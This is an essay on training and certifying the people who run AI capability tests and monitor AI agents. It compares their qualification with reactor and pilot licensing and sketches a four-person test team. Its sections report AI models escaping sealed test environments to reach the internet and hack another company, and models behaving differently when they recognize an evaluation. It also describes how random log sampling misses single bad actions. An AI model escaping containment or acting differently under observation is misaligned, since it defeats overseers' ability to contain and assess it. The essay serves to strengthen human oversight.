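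Companies that sign Europe's voluntary code for general-purpose AI agree to have independent evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is as safe as one already found to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is understandable because few people have the skill, but companies can claim it most easily for new kinds of models, which most need independent testing.

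### No published standard for the staff

No major AI laboratory appears to have published a qualification standard for the people who run its tests or answer its alerts. Such a standard would set out what a person must know, which faults they must have practiced handling, who tests them, and when they must be retested. The laboratories' safety frameworks instead focus on which model abilities are dangerous and what protections those abilities require. OpenAI has an internal group of safety leaders that reviews those protections, but having this group does not show that the engineer on the night shift can recognize when a model has escaped.

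Outsiders can't check how well the companies train their staff, though the private training may well be thorough and many of them have strong backgrounds in security or machine learning. A member of the public can look up how many years a Californian must have held a driver's license before testing an automated car, but not what a laboratory requires of the person who decides at night whether a hacking test should continue.

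## How far the methods carry over to AI

An AI laboratory writing a qualification standard for its test staff could borrow much of it from the methods used for reactors and aircraft. But each of those methods depends on something the laboratory may not have.

| Method | What it needs | What an AI laboratory has |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People from similar jobs | Security engineers and software testers |
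| Job analysis | Duties that stay the same long enough to list | Stable duties around the model, and a model that keeps changing |
| Hazard teaching | A list of known hazards | A year or so of serious incidents, and no complete list |
| Practice | A good substitute for the real system | The real model, in a sealed environment |
| Initial cadre | Teachers who have handled the system | Researchers who may have used it for a few weeks |
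| Examination | A written standard | No agreed standard, but plenty of material for tests |
| Outside observers | Access, skill and freedom to report | Promises of access |

### Choosing people and describing the job

The methods for selecting operators carry over fairly easily. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an AI system's output is right, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect its failures. A laboratory testing a model's hacking skills can hire security engineers as its domain experts, much as the *Savannah*'s trainers started with licensed marine engineers.

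Counting a crew's experience by the month works less well for AI. A month in a reactor control room normally makes an operator better, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI agents can make people worse, because someone who approves an agent's work all day stops practicing the skills needed to judge it. Much of their evidence comes from users' own reports and from research on chatbots and older automation, so it can't show how fast a security engineer's skills would fade. Still, a laboratory should hesitate to count a year of approving agents' code as a year of programming experience.

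An AI overseer's job is harder to analyze than a reactor operator's because the model keeps changing. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, whereas Vogtle's first operators spent nearly four years training for one design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names short development cycles as one reason it is difficult to identify the skills overseers need. Vogtle's control room also changed while its crews were training, but its design eventually settled.

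An analyst can separate the tasks that depend on the model from those that don't. Whichever model is used, someone has to check the network, limit the agents' access, keep the logs and stop the run. A new model changes how hard and important these tasks are more than it changes which tasks are needed.

Early power reactors had one use, making heat, but the same AI model can have countless uses, such as drafting police reports and searching a company's accounts. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that people can oversee a narrow tool because they only have to judge whether its output makes sense in context. A general-purpose model takes over the officer's analysis, and checking that analysis properly takes the time the model was supposed to save.

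This argument is a little too strong, because checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. An officer can confirm in a minute that a document the model cited exists, but checking whether the model missed a document may take as long as the original search. The analyst therefore has to study a particular use of the model, and a person qualified to oversee one use may be unprepared for another.

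### Hazards that nobody has listed

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way an agent might fail, because developers build agents to find their own way through a task. Early reactors had unlisted hazards too, such as the xenon that surprised Hanford's operators in 1944, but once physicists understood xenon, they could warn every later crew about it. Warnings about one AI model may not cover the next, which may have new abilities and therefore new hazards.

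Instructors do have recent incidents to teach from, including the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta also acknowledged that one of its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test and hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. At all three companies, a test environment had a route to the internet that staff had not intended, so every test team should learn to look for such routes.

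For hazards that nobody has seen yet, a team can copy the emergency procedures that reactor owners adopted after Three Mile Island, which protect a few essential functions whatever the cause. A test team might check four things: that the network stays closed, that the agents have only their assigned access, that the logs are complete, and that the stop command works. If any check fails, the team stops the run before investigating. This rule would probably have stopped OpenAI's hacking test in May 2026, when staff first saw forbidden internet access.

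### Agents that outpace their overseers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a human overseer. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. For an agent on a long task, approving each action is "impossible by construction". An overseer can watch for trouble, but only with a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

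If 200 agents each take an action every ten seconds, they take 72,000 actions an hour. An overseer who spends five seconds on each action can read 720 an hour, or 1 percent. If she picks them at random, she has a 1 percent chance of seeing any given bad action. If the agents take 100 bad actions in that hour, her chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Random sampling can therefore reveal repeated bad behavior, but it will usually miss a single serious act.

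Reactors can also change faster than people can respond, so the *Savannah*'s designers made emergency shutdowns automatic and left slower decisions, such as when to restart, to the crew. A laboratory can divide the work in the same way, with automatic limits that cut off an agent and people who decide whether it may continue. This is harder for AI because a reactor's limits are numbers, such as a temperature, while software has to classify a message between two agents as harmless or not.

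### Practice with a model that may recognize a test

Practice is easier to arrange for AI operators than it was for reactor crews. A laboratory can let trainees work with the actual model before release, whereas trainees at Vogtle had to rely on the designers' predictions of how the plant would behave. The laboratory can also give each trainee a copy of the environment and replay a recorded incident as often as needed.

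An AI model may behave differently in practice sessions than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that detects a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes research in which leading models, when asked, could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance.

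The evidence on how much this changes behavior is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its stated suspicions that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when researchers tempted it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behavior. Both results may be right, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The effect may also depend on the model, as another study found that it varied in size and direction from one model to another.

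An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, a problem that reactors don't present. Volkswagen's diesel cars offer a closer precedent. Their software recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution fully only during them, and European regulators later added tests on the open road. A laboratory can similarly compare a model's behavior in tests with logs of its real use.

This matters more for judging the model than for training its overseers. An instructor who wants trainees to see an agent escape can replay a real escape or write one, and the trainees' response will be genuine even if the escape is scripted. But trainees who have practiced only with a well-behaved model may come to expect good behavior.

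### Teachers, examiners and observers

The first instructors for a new model will probably come from its developer, as they do for a new aircraft. An aircraft type may fly for decades, which gives its first instructors time to gain experience, but if a laboratory replaces its model every few months, its instructors will always be new to the model they teach. Engineers who have investigated earlier escapes may be better instructors than the new model's designers, because what they know about how tests go wrong will still apply to later models.

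Examiners need a written standard, and there may not be one even for approving AI models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, one commentator's account, claimed in June 2026 that the US government was in effect licensing the most advanced models, although nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to pass. If a staff examination also lacked an agreed standard, candidates could not prepare for it or challenge the result.

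*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection to reach an independent judgment. Only expertise belongs to the reviewer. The other four depend on the job, and an unannounced drill during a normal shift could show whether the job provides them.

AI also gives examiners a steady supply of mistakes to test people with, which they never had with reactors. A laboratory can plant known errors in agents' output and count how many an overseer catches. If she catches 40 out of 50, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 67 and 89 percent. Mitchell and colleagues recommended planting errors and giving overseers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warned that monitoring people this way is a form of workplace surveillance,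 and that people learn to satisfy whatever measure their employer uses.

Outside observers can already be useful. In 2026 an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of an Anthropic model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Anthropic's own account of the incident. An evaluator who depended on a favorable result would have found it harder to admit that the test was inconclusive.

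### Proposals to license AI staff

*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) makes the most detailed case for licenses. Sharma, a law scholar, wants AI engineers to form a profession like medicine. Federal or state law would require a license to build AI. A body of AI engineers would set the entry requirements, write the codes of practice, and have the power to suspend or revoke licenses. People harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice.

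Sharma's best argument is that a license protects the engineer as well as the public. An engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety check could cite a professional duty to refuse, and the company would risk liability by insisting. Critics say that AI has no settled standards, but Sharma replied that professions usually begin with crude rules against the worst practices and improve them over time.

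Others would license different people. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants to hold everyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety to the standards of licensed engineers. It represents those engineers, so it has an interest in the result. Mittelstadt, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), suggested first licensing developers of riskier or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023) proposes a new regulated profession with compulsory insurance. Governments could introduce this profession by requiring its members on public contracts.

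The record of licensing software engineers is discouraging. Texas became the first state to license them in 1998, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022). The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed the idea as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. Few other states showed interest, and Texas allowed broad exemptions and enforced the rule weakly. A reader of *The AI driver's licence*, a similar proposal on the forum LessWrong, objected that licenses would reward obedience to arbitrary rules and help companies keep out competitors.

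*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) raises the problem that a license normally certifies a person's judgment, so it is unclear what it certifies when the judgment came from an AI system. The paper suggests certifying a particular way of working with AI instead of the whole practitioner. This would suit test teams, since a laboratory could certify that an engineer can run one kind of test with one set of safeguards.

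Sharma's proposal mainly concerns people who build AI. Nuclear regulators license the person at the controls, and the nearest equivalent in an AI laboratory is the engineer who decides at night whether a test continues. A professional duty to stop a test would help that engineer most, but few people could yet examine candidates for the job.

American politicians have recently proposed licensing companies and systems instead. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require companies to hold a charter and executives to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches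 Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The risk of prison for false certification would give executives a good reason to check that operators on every shift are competent.

### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. In London, police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which raised the number in detention. Explanations of the algorithm did not help people use it better, and automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

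Green's second claim is that a useless overseer is worse than none. The overseer's presence reassures the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a clerk who had little control over the system. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticized the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to companies' misleading environmental claims.

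Green wanted an agency to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm. He did not want to remove people and let the algorithms decide.

Gaube and colleagues accepted that oversight often fails and is sometimes impossible, but they thought organizations could design it better, with at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, a system designer might notice errors increasing across many reports, and a compliance officer might order the supplier to retrain the system. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. Uber's test driver met the first two, since she could have braked and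 could have seen the road, but she was looking at her phone.

Green's evidence comes largely from decisions about people, such as bail and welfare, where an overseer may never learn that she was wrong. A test team can find out within minutes whether an agent has reached the internet. His argument therefore applies less to a person who enforces a clear stopping rule than to one who approves hundreds of plausible-looking actions. One of his examples also counts against his argument, because staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

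His warning about blame applies directly to training, because a certificate makes it easier to say that the operator should have known better, even if the company gave her 200 agents to watch. A laboratory can meet his demand for evidence by publishing how many planted errors its overseers catch under normal workloads.

### Safety that does not depend on an operator

Some people would rather make the system safe enough that the overseer's skill matters less. The nuclear precedent is Part 53, which drops individual licenses for operators at plants whose core safety functions do not rely on people. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), argues that operators should know a system's limits and that the system should also have safeguards that stop it from operating beyond them.

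Several proposals would have a government check such safeguards beforehand. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers might eventually have to make a structured argument, called a safety case, that a large training run is acceptably safe. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares approval of AI systems to the FAA's approval of aircraft designs. In aviation, though, an aircraft with an approved design still needs a licensed pilot.

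The comparison with Part 53 works better for the test environment than for the model. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor vessel loses through its walls, but nobody can calculate in the same way what a model will do with a tool it has never used. A computer with no physical connection to the internet, though, can't reach another company's servers, however capable the model on it is. A laboratory can use this protection in many tests, but customers can't, because an agent that answers their email needs a network connection.

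The misconfigured tests of 2026 show that a sealed environment designed to run without an operator may still need a careful one to set it up.

### An illustration: a test team of four

The team and numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory wants to test whether a new model can break into computers. The model can run commands, browse a simulated internet and store files, and up to 200 copies work at once. Everyone on the team has several years' experience in security or machine learning.

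| Role | Tasks | Hazards to know |
|---|---|---|
| Test lead | Writes the plan and stopping rules, approves each start and restart | Tasks that agents can't finish without breaking the rules; pressure to continue an expensive run |
| Environment engineer | Builds the sandbox, limits access, checks every connection | Shared services with a route outside; passwords that several agents share |
| Monitor | Reads alerts, samples the logs, pauses the run | Fatigue; messages between agents; summaries that don't match actions |
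| Independent reviewer | Checks the plan, plants errors, can stop the run, reports to someone outside the team | Models that recognize a test; reliance on the lead's account |

The reviewer's separate reporting line follows a recommendation by Mitchell and colleagues that nobody who benefits from approving an AI system's work should also oversee it. Any of the four can pause the run, but only the lead and the reviewer together can restart it.

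Each person then practices the job, passes a test and does it once under supervision.

| Role | Practice exercise | Pass criterion | Supervised first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test lead | Handles a replayed incident in which evidence arrives piece by piece | Pauses within ten minutes of the first unexplained connection, in three different versions | Leads a short run beside an experienced lead who can overrule |
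| Environment engineer | Searches a copy of the sandbox for planted faults | Finds all five routes to the internet and eight of ten lesser faults | Seals the sandbox, and a second engineer checks it before the model starts |
| Monitor | Watches a two-hour replay containing 20 planted bad actions | Catches at least 18, with no more than two false alarms | Watches ten agents while an experienced monitor watches the same feed separately |
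| Independent reviewer | Compares a test report with the full logs | Finds every planted contradiction and writes down what the test can't show | Reviews a finished test, then a live one with another reviewer |

The monitor's test separates strong candidates from weak ones fairly well. Someone who catches 95 percent of bad actions in the long run would find at least 18 of the 20 planted actions about 92 percent of the time, and someone who catches 80 percent would do so about 21 percent of the time. The instructor has to vary the planted actions, or later candidates will hear what to look for.

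After each of the four has passed separately, they work together on an older model whose behavior they know. Next they run one copy of the new model, then ten, then 200, and review the logs before each increase, much as a reactor crew holds at several levels while raising power. Before the test starts, the lead writes down which results would end it.

The initial training might take these hours:

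| | Lead | Engineer | Monitor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared course on past incidents and stopping rules | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Course for the role | 16 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Practice | 16 | 16 | 24 | 12 |
| Examination | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supervised runs | 12 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| **Total** | **64** | **68** | **76** | **64** |

The team's total is 272 hours. Each person spends less than a tenth of the 880 hours that Hallam's operators spent in their first program, mainly because Hallam had to teach its staff physics and the equipment from scratch.

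When the model changes, the team should not have to repeat everything. What it repeats depends on the change:

- If the new version has the same tools and similar abilities, each person takes a two-hour briefing and a four-hour supervised run. That is 24 hours for the team.
- If the model has a new tool or is clearly better at hacking, each person takes a four-hour briefing, eight hours of new exercises, a two-hour test and a four-hour supervised run. That is 72 hours for the team.
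- If the sandbox or the monitoring software changes, the engineer or the monitor repeats the practical test, even if the model is the same.

With four small model changes and four large ones in a year, the team would spend 384 hours on retraining. That is 96 hours per person, or about 5 percent of an 1,800-hour working year. The laboratory may not know beforehand whether a change is small, because the test is meant to measure the model's abilities. It should treat a new model as a large change until the first runs with a few copies suggest otherwise.

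These figures leave out the instructors' time and the work of building the exercises, which could easily exceed the trainees' hours. They are also based on the team running tests only while all four members are at work. Keeping one monitor on duty around the clock takes about five people, which would add 304 hours to the initial training. The lead, the engineer and the reviewer would also each need a qualified deputy to answer a call at night.
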